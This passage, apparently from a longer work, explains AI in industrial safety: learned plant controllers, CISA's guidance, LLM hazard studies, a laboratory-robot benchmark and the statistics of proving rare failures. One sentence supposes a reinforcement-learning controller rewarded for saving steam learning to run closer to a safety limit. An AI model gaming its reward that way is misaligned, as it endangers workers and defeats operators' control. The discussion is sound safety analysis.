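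The mill's owner would therefore need to test the installed cameras further with harmless artificial smoke, by day and night, with machines running and dirt on the lens. Months of ordinary recordings would show how often steam or welding sets off a false alarm. If the mill has no other detector that works under its high roof, a camera that passes these tests could give workers their first automatic warning.

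## Industrial plant: control, monitoring and advice

A chemical plant normally has two separate automatic systems. The ordinary control system keeps the process running well, for example by adjusting a valve many times a minute to hold a reactor at 180 °C. The *safety instrumented system* acts only when a reading crosses a set limit, such as 220 °C, and then shuts down part of the plant. How much harm a faulty AI system can do depends largely on which of the two it is part of.

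### Control and protection

In a safety instrumented system, a sensor measures the temperature, a logic unit compares it with the limit, and a shutdown valve cuts off the heat. All three have to work. If the sensor fails on 0.3% of demands, the logic unit on 0.02% and the valve on 0.6%, the probability of failure on demand (PFD) is about 0.0092, just inside SIL 2. Replacing the sensor with a perfect AI system would only reduce the PFD to 0.0062, because the valve could still stick.

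Engineers give the safety system its own sensor and valve so that a fault in ordinary control can't disable it. If a learned controller overheats a reactor, the safety system shuts the reactor down and the company loses a batch. But if both systems use the same temperature sensor and it reads 50 degrees too low, the controller overheats the reactor and the safety system doesn't shut it down. This would be a common-cause failure, like the stuck gauge at Buncefield.

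Separating the safety system from the controller limits the effect of the controller's errors but doesn't make them harmless. If the reactor overheats once in ten years under manual control, a safety system with a PFD of 0.0092 allows about one accident in 1,100 years. If a learned controller overheats it once a year, the same safety system allows about one in 110 years. A safety system also covers only the hazards its designers foresaw. A learned controller may combine valve positions in a way no operator would, and the safety system may have no shutdown limit for the resulting conditions.

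*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) gives advice on where AI belongs in such a plant. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published it with eight partner agencies, from seven countries in all. It covers the computer systems that monitor and control physical equipment. Models that make predictions from sensor readings typically run close to the machinery, while language models typically run in the company's business network, sometimes on data exported from the plant. The agencies recommend sending data out to the AI system instead of giving it permanent access to the plant's network. A language model connected this way can't control equipment directly, though it can still give an engineer bad advice.

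### Predicting equipment faults

A worn pump bearing often vibrates and runs hot for weeks before it fails. A model that recognises these signs can warn maintenance staff in time to replace the bearing at a planned stop. This is one of the least dangerous uses of AI in a plant, because the model can't operate any equipment and the plant keeps its other protections.

CISA works through an invented example in which a company wants 30 days' warning of failures in an industrial generator. The company hopes to cut downtime by 25% and maintenance costs by 15%. The only risk CISA lists in the example is that staff might replace equipment too early. It omits the opposite error, in which the model gives no warning and the generator fails.

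As with flashover warnings, the benefit depends on people keeping up their own checks. Suppose a refinery's pumps develop 50 serious faults a year and inspectors find 40 of them. If a model finds half of the other 10, five remain undetected. If the refinery cancels the inspections and the model finds 30 of the 50, 20 remain undetected, twice as many as with inspectors alone.

Fault prediction, used alongside inspections, can prevent accidents as well as save money. For example, a failing pump seal can release flammable liquid. Making a repair at a planned stop may also avoid an emergency shutdown and an extra restart, and restarts are among the most dangerous periods in a plant's operation.

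### Gas leaks and people near machines

A conventional fixed gas detector measures only the gas that reaches it, so it can miss a leak if the wind blows the gas away. An infrared camera can show methane from a distance, because methane absorbs some infrared wavelengths, and a learned model can search the images for a plume day and night. The camera relies on contrast between the gas and its background, so a plume at the same temperature as the wall behind it is almost invisible. Steam can also look like a leak. Cameras therefore work best as an addition to fixed detectors, which have different weaknesses.

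Ordinary cameras can help too. At Buncefield, security cameras recorded a white mist of petrol vapour spreading from the tank for more than 20 minutes before the explosion. A model that recognised the vapour could have given staff most of that time to stop the delivery and evacuate people. It would have had to distinguish the vapour from winter fog, or staff would have learned to ignore its alarms.

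Companies also use cameras to detect people near forklifts, presses and robots. If the camera only warns a driver, the driver may still see a person it misses. If it stops the machine, it is part of a safety function, and its response time matters. Suppose a person walks at 1.6 metres a second, the model takes 0.3 seconds to detect them and the machine takes another 0.7 seconds to stop. Detection must then start when the person is at least 1.6 metres from the danger. To avoid false stops, the designer might require three detections in a row at five images a second, which adds 0.4 seconds, or another 0.64 metres.

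More images don't help much if the model fails to recognise a particular posture. A mechanic kneeling behind a machine may be hard to detect in every image, and mechanics work in that position more often than most people. A useful test would include people who are crouching, carrying large objects or partly hidden, with separate results for each.

The best safety argument for cameras and inspection robots is that they keep people out of dangerous areas. If staff make 1,000 inspection rounds a year in a unit containing toxic gas and a robot does 900 of them instead, inspectors have 90% fewer rounds on which a leak could poison them. This can be worthwhile even if the robot finds slightly fewer leaks than a person would, as long as fixed detectors still protect everyone else.

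### Learned control of a distillation column

In January 2022, a learned controller took over two valves on a distillation column, which separates liquids by their boiling points, at a chemical plant in Yokkaichi, Japan. The column produces butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber, from a mixture of substances that boil at nearly the same temperature. Operators had adjusted the valves by hand because conventional automation could not cope with sudden changes in the weather. Yokogawa, which made the controller, and JSR, which owned the plant at the time, reported that the controller ran the column for 35 days with essentially no human intervention and that all the product met the required standards (Yokogawa, 2022).

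The controller used *reinforcement learning*, in which a program tries different actions, receives a score for the results and adjusts its choices to score higher. Trial and error on a real column would be dangerous, so Yokogawa trained the controller in a simulator built from the plant's design data. Engineers then tested it on past operating records, including times when problems occurred, and on live readings. Experienced operators judged whether its instructions made sense, and at first entered its proposed valve settings themselves. The companies connected it directly to the valves only after these checks. They kept the existing interlocks and planned what to do if the AI malfunctioned.

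The plant formally adopted the controller after almost a year of use. According to Yokogawa (2023), the controller used 40% less steam than manual control and stayed stable while the outdoor temperature varied by about 40 °C. The companies observed no problems.

The companies reported these figures themselves, and most measure efficiency. They are good evidence that a learned controller can do a job that conventional automation could not, but weak evidence about rare failures. Even SIL 1 allows no more than one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours of continuous use, while the trial lasted 840 hours and a full year has only 8,760. Neither announcement compares how often the safety system had to act before and after the change, although that would be better evidence about safety than the steam figure.

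Yokogawa's accounts also differ on whether the controller stayed the same. The 2023 announcement cites the continued use of the same model after plant changes during a maintenance shutdown as a sign of robustness. But according to Yokogawa's undated customer story *"A world's first" is now routine*, a new and more stable version started work in April 2022, after the shutdown. If the second account is right, there is less evidence that one model could handle a modified plant.

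According to the customer story, several operators phoned a colleague during the 35 days to ask whether they could stop the AI, because it moved the valves in ways they had not thought of. Staff now describe its reliability as 100%. They say they never worried about the trial, because the plant has separate safety instrumentation and they could always stop the AI and return to normal operation.

For these two valves, however, normal operation meant adjustment by hand. CISA warns that heavy reliance on AI can cause staff to lose the manual skills they need when the AI fails. In a few years, the operators on duty may never have run the column by hand during a storm. The plant would have to schedule regular practice to keep this fallback usable. CISA also advises caution with AI that acts directly on a process, because a problem can escalate before operators notice it.

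Yokogawa has since used the same method in a more dangerous process. At Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, several learned controllers work together to remove acid gases from natural gas. These gases can include hydrogen sulphide, which is deadly even at low concentrations. *Yokogawa Electric Deploys AI Solution at Aramco’s Fadhili Gas Plant* (Cook, 2025) reports that the plant uses 10–15% less steam and amine, the chemical that absorbs the acid gases, and about 5% less power. Hydrocarbon Engineering's *Aramco and Yokogawa announce major AI milestone* describes a similar sequence of simulator training and checks. Yokogawa then connected the controllers to the control system so that the plant's existing safety functions still applied. The companies introduced the controllers in three phases.

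Learned control could make such plants safer, since a steadier process approaches its limits less often and operators have fewer chances to make mistakes. But this depends on the score the controller learns to maximise. A controller rewarded for saving steam may learn to run closer to a limit unless its designers also penalise that.

### AI inside the protective function

A learned model in the safety instrumented system would be the plant's last automatic protection. Myklebust and colleagues expect plants to use AI there only rarely, and CISA warns that AI systems may not meet the safety standards that critical plants require. However, CISA also reports that some modern controllers already run small trained models for tasks that include keeping equipment in a known safe state.

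A fixed limit is much easier to test than a model. A technician can send a false reading of 221 °C to the logic unit and check that the valve closes. If a model combines 30 readings, testing one combination shows very little about how it will respond to another.

A model could still help where no single reading shows the danger. For example, a chemical reaction may be starting to run out of control while its temperature, pressure and cooling flow are all within their limits. The model could have the power to trigger a shutdown early but never to prevent one. If it missed a danger, the plant would then still have the same protection as before. The main drawback would be false shutdowns, each of which leads to another startup.

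### What records of normal running leave out

A plant may store readings from thousands of sensors for years and still have almost no data about accidents. Dangerous conditions are rare, and the safety system stops most of them before they cause an accident. If it shuts down a reactor at 220 °C, the records show the temperature rising to 220 °C and then falling. They don't show whether the reaction would have levelled off at 225 °C or burst the vessel. A model can learn to predict shutdowns from these records, but it can't learn which shutdowns prevented an accident.

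Startups are also rare in the data. Suppose a plant runs for four years between major stops and takes two days to restart. If it stores one reading a minute from each sensor, the startup produces 2,880 readings per sensor. These are only 0.14% of the total, and they all describe the same startup. The next startup may begin with a different fault or crew.

Readings that would signal a problem during steady operation can be normal during startup, when vessels fill and temperatures rise. During maintenance, staff may disconnect sensors or open pipes that are usually closed. A model trained mostly on steady operation may raise so many false alarms during startup and maintenance that operators switch it off when they need it most.

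CISA says one obstacle to using AI in plants is that rare, safety-related cases are hard to capture, and that dealing with this requires the knowledge of experienced operators. Simulators can provide more examples, but NIST's bedroom fires showed the effect of using the wrong burning rate in a simulator. A chemical plant simulator could be similarly wrong about a blocked pipe or an unexpected reaction.

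### A gauge outside its range at Texas City

On 23 March 2005, operators at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, restarted a distillation tower about 52 metres tall after maintenance. During normal operation the tower held about 2 metres of liquid, and its level gauge could not measure more than about 2.7 metres. Operators often filled the tower above the gauge's range during startups, because too little liquid could damage the furnace that heated it. During the night, one high-level alarm sounded and stayed on, but a separate alarm failed to sound.

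Shortly before 10 a.m., the day shift began pumping in more liquid while the valve that should have drained it from the bottom was closed. By about 1 p.m. the liquid was roughly 48 metres deep, but the gauge showed 2.4 metres and falling slowly. Once liquid covered the gauge completely, its reading no longer depended on the depth. The reading fell because the liquid was getting warmer and therefore less dense. The operators could not check the level by eye because the sight glass was too dirty.

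Liquid spilled into the pipe at the top of the tower, forced the relief valves open and erupted from a nearby vent stack. The vapour exploded, killing 15 people and injuring 180.

The gauge would also have misled a learned model that relied on it. During steady operation, a reading of 2.4 metres and falling means the level is slightly high and returning to normal. Records of earlier startups might have made the model even less likely to give a warning, because operators had overfilled the tower before without an explosion.

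The flow readings were better evidence, because they showed that liquid had been entering the tower for about three hours and almost none had left, so the level had to be rising. A simple program could have subtracted one flow from the other and raised an alarm, but the control-room display did not show the two flows together. A model trained to detect unusual patterns might have failed to flag the imbalance, because liquid normally enters a tower before any leaves during a startup. For this hazard, a calculation based on the conservation of mass would have been more dependable than a model trained on past data.

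All 15 people who died were contractors in or near temporary offices close to the unit, and none was running the tower. Moving them further away would have saved them even if every instrument had failed. AI that lets people do more of their work remotely can protect them in the same way, without having to recognise an unusual startup.

### Language models as advisers on hazards

Language models can help people look for hazards. In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), the team works from guide words such as "more", "less" and "reverse". When it applies "more" to the liquid level in a tower, it asks what could make the level too high, what would follow and which safeguards exist. The work is slow and repetitive, and a tired team can overlook something.

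Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?*, gave GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, a Llama model and a Gemini model the same plant diagram and asked each to produce a complete HAZOP study. All four results scored above 86% for similarity to a worksheet prepared by experts, but only 19% to 37% of the models' accident scenarios made sense.

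These results are compatible because similarity of wording is a poor measure of whether a scenario is right. "The valve sticks open and the tank overflows" differs by one word from "the valve sticks shut and the tank overflows", but for an inlet valve only the first is possible. The Gemini model produced the most scenarios, about 34 per worksheet. If its share of valid scenarios was within the reported range, seven to 13 of them were usable and the experts would have had to reject the rest.

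Most of the safeguards the models generated were procedures, such as telling an operator to check something, and few were equipment. The British rules for petrol tanks give only limited credit for an operator's response, so a team could adopt many of these safeguards and still need a shutdown valve.

Language models can produce better results if people check their work in stages. Fraunhofer IKS, a German research institute, developed a method in which a model first drafts a description of the system for people to review and only then proposes hazards. In a small manufacturing case, this produced better hazard lists than an ordinary language model and took less of the experts' time than a conventional workshop, but the lists were less complete than those of experts working alone. The team can dismiss a false hazard in a few minutes, but the plant may have no protection against a real one that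 everyone overlooks.

The institute also has a tool that helps people work out the required safety integrity level (SIL). If it led them to underestimate how often demands arise, as some companies may have done after Buncefield, the plant could end up with a safety function that is too weak.

A language model might also help operators interpret live readings. *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Multi-Sensor Physical Hazard Assessment* (Iqbal, 2026) tested five models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on 60 scenarios. The models scored between 0.975 and 1 when a single sensor exceeded its limit, but only 0 to 0.208 on one question and 0 to 0.592 on another when several sensors rose together and stayed below their limits.

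The models did best at detecting readings above their limits, which a simple alarm already does. The test is small and the models are old. It is also debatable when several raised readings deserve a warning, because a model that always gave one would produce many false alarms. The result is a good reason for operators not to treat the lack of a warning from a language model as a sign of safety, but it doesn't show that newer models would fail in the same way.

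#### Hazards in a laboratory

Laboratories raise similar problems on a smaller scale. A robot that handles chemicals has to notice an open flame or a missing label and know when to refuse an instruction. *LABSHIELD* (Sun, Chi and colleagues, 2026) tested 33 models on 164 laboratory tasks, using pictures from cameras on a robot's head, torso and wrists. The models answered 1,439 multiple-choice questions. They also listed the hazards in each scene in their own words, judged the risk and planned what to do. The right response was to stop and alert someone in the moderate-risk tasks and to refuse in the high-risk ones.

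| | Multiple-choice score | Safety score on open answers | Moderate- and high-risk tasks rated too safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 92.0% | 87.3% | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 76.4% | 53.7% | 32.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.1% | 52.6% | 22.9% |
| o3 | 78.5% | 48.5% | 45.7% |

OpenAI's o3 had the best multiple-choice score of the models in the main results, but it underestimated the danger in nearly half of the riskier tasks. GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet had the same multiple-choice score, but their safety scores differed by almost ten points. A multiple-choice question often mentions the hazard in one of its answers, whereas a robot has to detect the hazard without that hint.

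The models had particular trouble with glassware. They tended to focus on opaque, high-contrast objects and miss transparent containers, which in a laboratory may hold acid. Sharper images and close-up views from the wrist cameras helped. The models' safety performance dropped substantially when the researchers removed the explicit safety rules from the instructions.

GPT-4o graded parts of the open answers, so the exact scores are uncertain. It rated GPT-5.2's plans at 86.6% for being workable and safe, close to the 88.4% for people, but only half of GPT-5.2's plans matched the experts' plans, compared with 85.4% for people. The human scores came from trained annotators, who may have found it easier to answer in the expected form. Even so, the gap in underestimated risks is large. The newest models in the study date from late 2025, so later ones may have narrowed it.

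#### The agencies' position on safety decisions

CISA and its partners concluded that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in plants. They argue that AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions on its own, and that it can produce plausible but false information. They say people should remain responsible for safety, and plants should switch back to conventional automation or manual control when an AI system performs badly. They also want staff to learn to check the system's output by other means, such as a separate temperature sensor or their own senses.

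The guidance is voluntary and comes mainly from cybersecurity agencies, not from the regulators that inspect chemical plants. It includes no tests of language models. The agencies' caution is still reasonable given the results on hazard studies and laboratory robots, although those tests used models that are no longer the best available.

The guidance does not rule out using language models as advisers. A HAZOP team could finish its own search for hazards and then ask a model for any the team had missed. If the model proposed 30 more scenarios and only one was both new and real, the team would have spent an hour or two finding a hazard that might otherwise have stayed in the plant for decades. Asking the model first would be riskier, because the team might spend its time correcting the model's list and never think of the hazards missing from it.

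## How much testing shows that failures are rare

Ten passed tests are too few to show that an overfill function fails on no more than one demand in 200. A function that fails on one demand in ten, 20 times that limit, has a 35% chance of passing all ten. A simple formula gives the number of tests needed, but for the strictest limits no one could carry out that many.

### Counting tests without a failure

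Suppose a function fails on each demand with probability p, and its failures are independent. The chance that it passes n tests in a row is (1 − p)^n. If the function fails on one demand in ten, this chance drops below 5% at the 29th test. A tester who sees 29 passes and no failures can therefore claim with 95% confidence that the failure probability is below 0.1. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 gives the number of tests for any other limit:

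n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and the tester rounds n up. For small values of p, n is roughly 3 divided by p.

| Claim: failure probability below | Tests needed with no failures | Tests needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 29 | 46 |
| 0.01 | 299 | 473 |
| 0.005 (1 in 200) | 598 | 947 |
| 0.001 | 2,995 | 4,742 |
| 0.0001 | about 30,000 | about 47,400 |

The least strict limits for SIL 1, 2, 3 and 4 are 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and 0.0001, so each level takes about ten times as many tests as the one below it.

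One failure doesn't rule out a claim, but it raises the number of tests by nearly 60%. The calculation then has to include the chance of exactly one failure:

(1 − p)^n + n × p × (1 − p)^(n − 1) = 0.05

The tester has to choose the number of tests in advance. A tester who always plans 598 tests and extends them to 947 after one failure has about a 7.6% chance, instead of 5%, of accepting a function that fails on one demand in 200. The figure of 947 also applies only if nobody repairs the function after the failure, because the repaired function may behave differently.

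The 95% is how often the method would reject a function that is only just too unreliable, not the probability that a particular function is good enough. The method can also reject good functions. One that fails on only one demand in 2,000, ten times better than the limit, still has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 598 tests. Developers therefore have to aim for a failure rate well below the limit.

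### Thirteen fires and 598 overfills

NIST tested its first two flashover models on 13 real house fires. Even if a model had predicted all 13 correctly, a tester could claim only that its miss rate was below about 21%. Perhaps only 11 of the fires flashed over, and a perfect score on those would give a limit of about 24%. Both figures apply only to fires like these, which all burned in the same type of house.

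For the tank, the owner needs 598 demands without a failure. If a tank comes close to overfilling once a decade, that takes about 5,980 tank-years. An owner with ten tanks would wait about 600 years, while an industry that pooled records from 1,000 similar tanks would wait about six. These figures count every dangerous filling, including those an operator stops. The model can run alongside the existing protection, and the owner can check afterwards whether it would have closed the valve.

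Staged tests are much quicker. If a crew can stage a realistic overfill in ten minutes, 598 of them take about 100 hours. The result then depends on how closely the staged overfills resemble real ones.

### What the formula assumes

The formula assumes that the tests come from real operating conditions, that they are independent, that someone judges each result correctly and that the system doesn't change.

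*Real operating conditions.* Suppose ice on a sensor always makes the model fail, and one real overfill in 50 happens with an icy sensor. The model then fails on at least 2% of real demands, four times the limit, but it could pass any number of staged tests in summer. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) points out that the same operating system can be far more reliable at one site than at another. The two software reliability researchers knew of no way to use results from one environment to predict reliability in another.

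Testers should count overfills, fires or leaks, and treat all the readings from one event as a single test, because those readings are not independent. A ten-minute overfill recorded once a second gives 600 readings. If the model is wrong about the overfill at the start, it will probably still be wrong a second later, so the 600 readings are much closer to one test than to 600.

If the people checking the results notice only half of the failures, 598 apparent passes support an upper limit of one failure in 100 instead of one in 200. Automatic checking is faster, but if the checker reads the same faulty sensor as the model, it will accept the model's mistakes.

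Estimating the failure probability from tests assumes that the system stays unchanged. A dirty camera lens, a new pump that fills the tank faster, or a supplier's change of fuel can alter that probability even if the model stays the same.

### Why an update can void the evidence

Retraining can change any of a model's adjustable numbers. The networks that D'Amour and colleagues trained show that models with equal average scores can behave differently in rare conditions. An engineer can often trace which functions a changed line of code affects in a conventional program, but nobody can reliably trace the effects of retraining a large network.

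Littlewood and Strigini argue that there is no limit to how much a bad fix can increase a program's failure rate. To be confident that a repaired program is at least as reliable as before, a tester has to run it for a long time without seeing a failure caused by the repair. Littlewood and Strigini also cite evidence that some large programs eventually reach a point where another fix is as likely to reduce reliability as to improve it.

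Frequent updates can therefore prevent an owner from ever collecting enough evidence. The 1,000 tanks in the example have about 100 demands a year, so if the supplier updates the model every year, each version faces only about that many. If a version passes them all, the owner can claim only that its failure probability is below about 3%, six times the limit, and then has to start again with the next version.

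An owner may not know about an update. A supplier that runs the model on its own servers can replace it without notice, and a camera maker can change how its cameras compress images. The owner can ask for a contract that fixes the version and requires notice of changes. The owner can also test a new version on recordings of past demands before using it. But if the developers trained the new version on the same recordings, a good result is weak evidence that it is reliable. Recordings are also less useful for testing a controller, because its actions would have changed what happened next.

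### Failures once in a billion hours

The aircraft target of less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours is very hard to test, and it isn't the strictest. Littlewood and Strigini cite a safety-critical processor for urban trains that must fail less than once in a trillion hours. They calculated what a tester could conclude about such systems after starting with no opinion about the failure rate:

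chance of no failure in the next s hours = t / (t + s), after t hours without a failure

After a system has run for 1,000 hours without a failure, it has a 50% chance of running another 1,000 without one, but only a 0.1% chance of running a million more. For a 50% chance of a billion hours without a failure, it would first have to run for a billion hours without one, or about 114,000 years. The method used for the test-count table requires 95% confidence and would take three times as long.

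Butler and Finelli of NASA came to the same conclusion in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. On average, the first failure would take 1.14 million years to appear with one copy of the system running, and 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

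Butler and Finelli also examined whether finding and fixing bugs would shorten the testing. In an earlier experiment, removing bugs had cut one program's failure rate from 98% of inputs to less than 0.1%. They extended this trend and calculated that the program would reach the aircraft target after 23 fixes, but that the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years of testing to appear. Later bugs take longer to find because the bugs that cause the most failures tend to show up first.

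Butler and Finelli allowed an exception for systems that rarely receive inputs and that engineers can test quickly. If a system receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time for the same target is 16 days. They put such systems outside the scope of their paper, which was about software that responds many times a second. But a tank's overfill protection also acts rarely, so fast testing could work for it if the tests are realistic.

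Nearly 20 years later, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) wrote in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that faster computers had made very long simulated tests practical. The main doubts then were whether the test equipment worked properly and judged the results correctly. Littlewood and Strigini also denied having set a universal limit, such as one failure in 10,000 demands, on the reliability that anyone can demonstrate. The limit depends on the system and on the evidence engineers can collect about it.

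Requirements had meanwhile become stricter. The protection system of a proposed British nuclear reactor needed a probability of failure on demand (PFD) no higher than one in a billion, compared with one in 10 million for the Sizewell B reactor 20 years earlier. By the formula, showing a PFD of one in a billion would take about three billion tests without a failure.

*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* explains that IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for software at SIL 4 but recognises that such testing can hardly demonstrate the very highest levels of reliability. One alternative is to design systems that don't need such reliable software. The 1993 paper cites British nuclear guidelines under which assessors could never assume that safety-critical software had a PFD better than one in 10,000. Separate protections had to provide any further reliability needed.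 Showing that software meets a limit of one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 tests, which is a lot of work but possible.

### Miles driven by self-driving cars

In the RAND report *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock applied the same reasoning to self-driving cars. They concluded that the cars would have to be driven hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to demonstrate their reliability in terms of deaths and injuries.

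The benchmark for human drivers was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports that a self-driving fleet would need to cover 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate was lower. That would take 100 cars more than 12 years, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour. At the time, no developer had logged more than about 1.3 million miles, according to Fortune (2016). Paddock said that even 10 million miles would not support statistical conclusions about safety. At the human rate, only about 0.1 deaths would be expected in 10 million miles, so a record of none would be very weak evidence that the fleet was safer.

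Estimating the fatality rate to within 20%, instead of just showing that it is below a limit, takes about 8.8 billion miles of driving, or 400 years for the same 100 cars. In a 2025 mailing-list discussion, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, one participant questioned the assumption of only 100 cars. If 100,000 cars each drove for an hour a day, 250 days a year, they would cover the distance in 14 years. The objection is fair, but those cars would be carrying people on public roads while the evidence was still being collected.

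The 50 million driverless miles that IIHS studied are strong evidence that Waymo's taxis have fewer ordinary crashes than human drivers. But at the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, we would expect only about half a death over that distance. If each death came from a separate crash, a fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have a 58% chance of causing none. Fifty million miles are therefore enough to show a large improvement in common crashes, but not in deaths.

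A safety analyst can use common crashes as a guide to rare ones if the two have similar causes. This is reasonable for many road accidents, since a car that brakes earlier should have fewer collisions of every severity. It is less reasonable for construction zones, where Waymo's cars had a weakness that barely affected the total. The 50 million miles were also driven over four years, during which the software probably changed several times.

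### Using what engineers already know

Aircraft makers rely on tests and on evidence about the design, the development process and earlier products. *Bayesian inference* combines this evidence with the test results. It starts with a *prior*, which gives the probability of each possible failure rate before the test, and updates those probabilities using the results.

The difficulty is choosing a prior that other people will accept. *Conservative Bayesian inference* asks experts for only a few beliefs and makes the most pessimistic assumption about everything else. Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that an overfill function has no dangerous faults at all. The most pessimistic assumption for the remaining 10% is that the function fails just over one time in 200, because a worse function would be more likely to fail a test and reveal itself. After n tests without a failure, the probability that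 the function is too unreliable is at most

0.1 × 0.995^n / (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.995^n)

This falls below 5% after 150 tests, about a quarter of the 598 needed without a prior. The number of tests needed with a prior depends heavily on how sure the assessor was at the start.

| Prior belief that the function has no dangerous faults | Tests needed with no failures |
|---|---|
| 50% | 588 |
| 80% | 311 |
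| 90% | 150 |
| 95% | 0 |

The last row illustrates the main objection, which is that the prior alone can be enough to support the claim, so an assessor who is already 95% sure doesn't need to test anything.

Littlewood and Strigini found the same problem with a different kind of prior. They asked what an observer would have to believe before a test to conclude, after 1,000 hours without a failure, that a system had an even chance of running for a million hours. In their example, the observer had to start out believing that the chance was about 46%, so the test raised the observer's estimate by only about four percentage points.

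Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) are more optimistic about conventional systems. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, they write that with strong prior assurance, n hours without a failure make another 10n failure-free hours likely. They suggest building confidence year by year. If a new system will run for 100,000 hours in its first year, the maker tests it for 10,000 hours before release, then uses the first year's record to support confidence in the second.

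This is a sensible way to introduce a system gradually, but most of the confidence still comes from the prior. If the maker is 95% sure that the system has no faults, the chance of a failure in the next 10n hours is at most 5% before any testing and at most about 3.6% after n hours without a failure. The yearly method also does not work if the maker keeps changing the system.

A prior can be well founded. If a company's method has always worked on similar products, its record is evidence about the next one. Littlewood and Strigini use a standard formula for this:

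expected chance of success next time = (n + 1) / (n + 2), after n successes in n attempts

Eight successes out of eight would justify a 90% probability that a company's ninth product is free of dangerous faults. But the company would have to know that the first eight really were free of such faults, and that the ninth was similar enough to them. Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing way to measure how similar two programs are.

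For a learned model, the prior is even harder to justify. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that prior assurance comes from understanding why a system works, and that nobody understands large networks well enough. They warn that systems with AI may not qualify for this method. Few engineers could be 90% sure that a smoke detector with millions of learned numbers will never miss a fire. The method is more useful for a simple program that checks the model's output and can shut down the plant on its own.

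### From a safety target to a test set

Safety targets usually apply to a whole function, such as warning a pilot, while developers test a model on single images. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) connects the two for an aircraft braking system with a camera that looks for No Entry signs at airports. The system warns the crew if the aircraft is taxiing towards a prohibited area. The crew also watch for signs, so the target is a modest one of no more than two missed signs in 10,000 taxi operations.

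The camera takes 12 images as the aircraft approaches a sign, and the system gives a warning if the model recognises the sign in at least six. It therefore fails to warn only if the model misses the sign in seven or more. If the model misses the sign in 10% of images, and the misses are independent, this happens about once in 20,000 approaches, which is within the limit. The system would reach the limit if the model missed the sign in about 12.4% of images. Pai therefore requires a miss rate of 10% or less in tests, so a model with 90% recall could be good enough.

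He then calculates how large the test set should be:

number of images = ln(2 / δ) / (2 × ε²)

Here ε is the largest acceptable difference between the measured error rate and the true one, and δ is the chance of exceeding it. Pai sets ε at 1.2 percentage points, half the gap between 10% and 12.4%, and δ at 0.001. These values require 26,393 independent images. He calls this number pessimistic because the formula works for any pattern of errors, and notes that other methods could justify a smaller set.

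The calculation's weakness is that it assumes misses in the 12 images are independent, which Pai accepts is false for consecutive video frames. If low sun hid the sign in all 12 images on one approach in 1,000, the average miss rate per image would rise by less than 0.1 percentage points, but the system would miss at least one sign in 1,000, five times the limit. Pai says the calculation serves only to set requirements, and rightly adds that developers must check them with realistic image sequences. Showing directly with 95% confidence that the system meets its target would take about 15,000 approaches without a missed warning, but the result wouldn't depend on whether misses in consecutive images were independent.

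Pai's method also leaves out signs that the system reports by mistake, which he plans to add.

### Separate results for each situation

A large test set can still contain very few examples of a dangerous situation. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026) propose in *CUBICS* keeping a separate record for each combination of conditions, such as rain at night or fog at dawn. The model can run in *shadow mode*, in which its outputs are recorded but control nothing, so testers can gather evidence without endangering anyone.

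For each situation, the method counts successes and failures and estimates

success rate = (successes + 1) / (successes + failures + 2)

The extra 1 and 2 stop the estimate from going to 0% or 100% after a few tests. The method also gives the uncertainty of each estimate. If the system can't determine which situation it was in, the method divides the evidence among the possible situations. For example, if there is an 80% probability that a miss happened in fog, it counts as 0.8 of a miss in fog.

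The researchers tried the method on an object detector and a large set of driving images. Overall, the detector found 65.3% of 24,650 people, and this figure seems very certain because the sample is so large.

| Situation | People found | People missed | Estimated success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All images | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65.3% |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65.0% |
| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 58.1% |
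| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25.0% |

The overall figure barely reflects the failures in fog because only 22 of the people appeared in foggy images. The researchers weighted the separate estimates by how often each situation occurred and got the same 65.3%, but with about 21 times as much uncertainty. An engineer who sees the separate results can keep the system out of fog or collect more foggy images. The foggy night images contained only one truck, which the detector missed, so the method estimates a 33% success rate for trucks in those conditions and marks it as highly uncertain.

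Separate records also show how much testing is still missing. To claim a miss rate below 1% in each of ten situations, a tester needs 299 tests without a failure in each, or 2,990 in total. Ten conditions with three values each, such as no rain, light rain and heavy rain, produce 59,049 combinations, most of which will have no examples. Herd and colleagues suggest grouping situations to reduce the number.

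The method has other limits. It counts old evidence as heavily as new, so a detector that has recently got worse can keep a good score. It treats missing a pedestrian right in front of the car the same as missing one far away. If the system mistakes clear weather for fog, easy successes raise the score for fog, especially when there are few real foggy examples. The combined estimate also leaves out any situation that nobody listed.

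## Searching for failures and proving their absence

Tests drawn at random from real operating conditions mostly cover cases that a model handles easily. If ice covers a tank's level sensor in one of every 50 overfills, a random sample of 1,000 overfills will include only about 20 with ice. Engineers can find failures faster by choosing dangerous conditions themselves or by having a program search for them. For some networks, they can also prove that a particular failure is impossible.

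### Tests based on known hazards

A tester can turn each accident scenario from a hazard analysis into a test. For a petrol tank, one test could be a delivery to a tank that is already nearly full. The tester then varies details such as the flow rate and the starting level.

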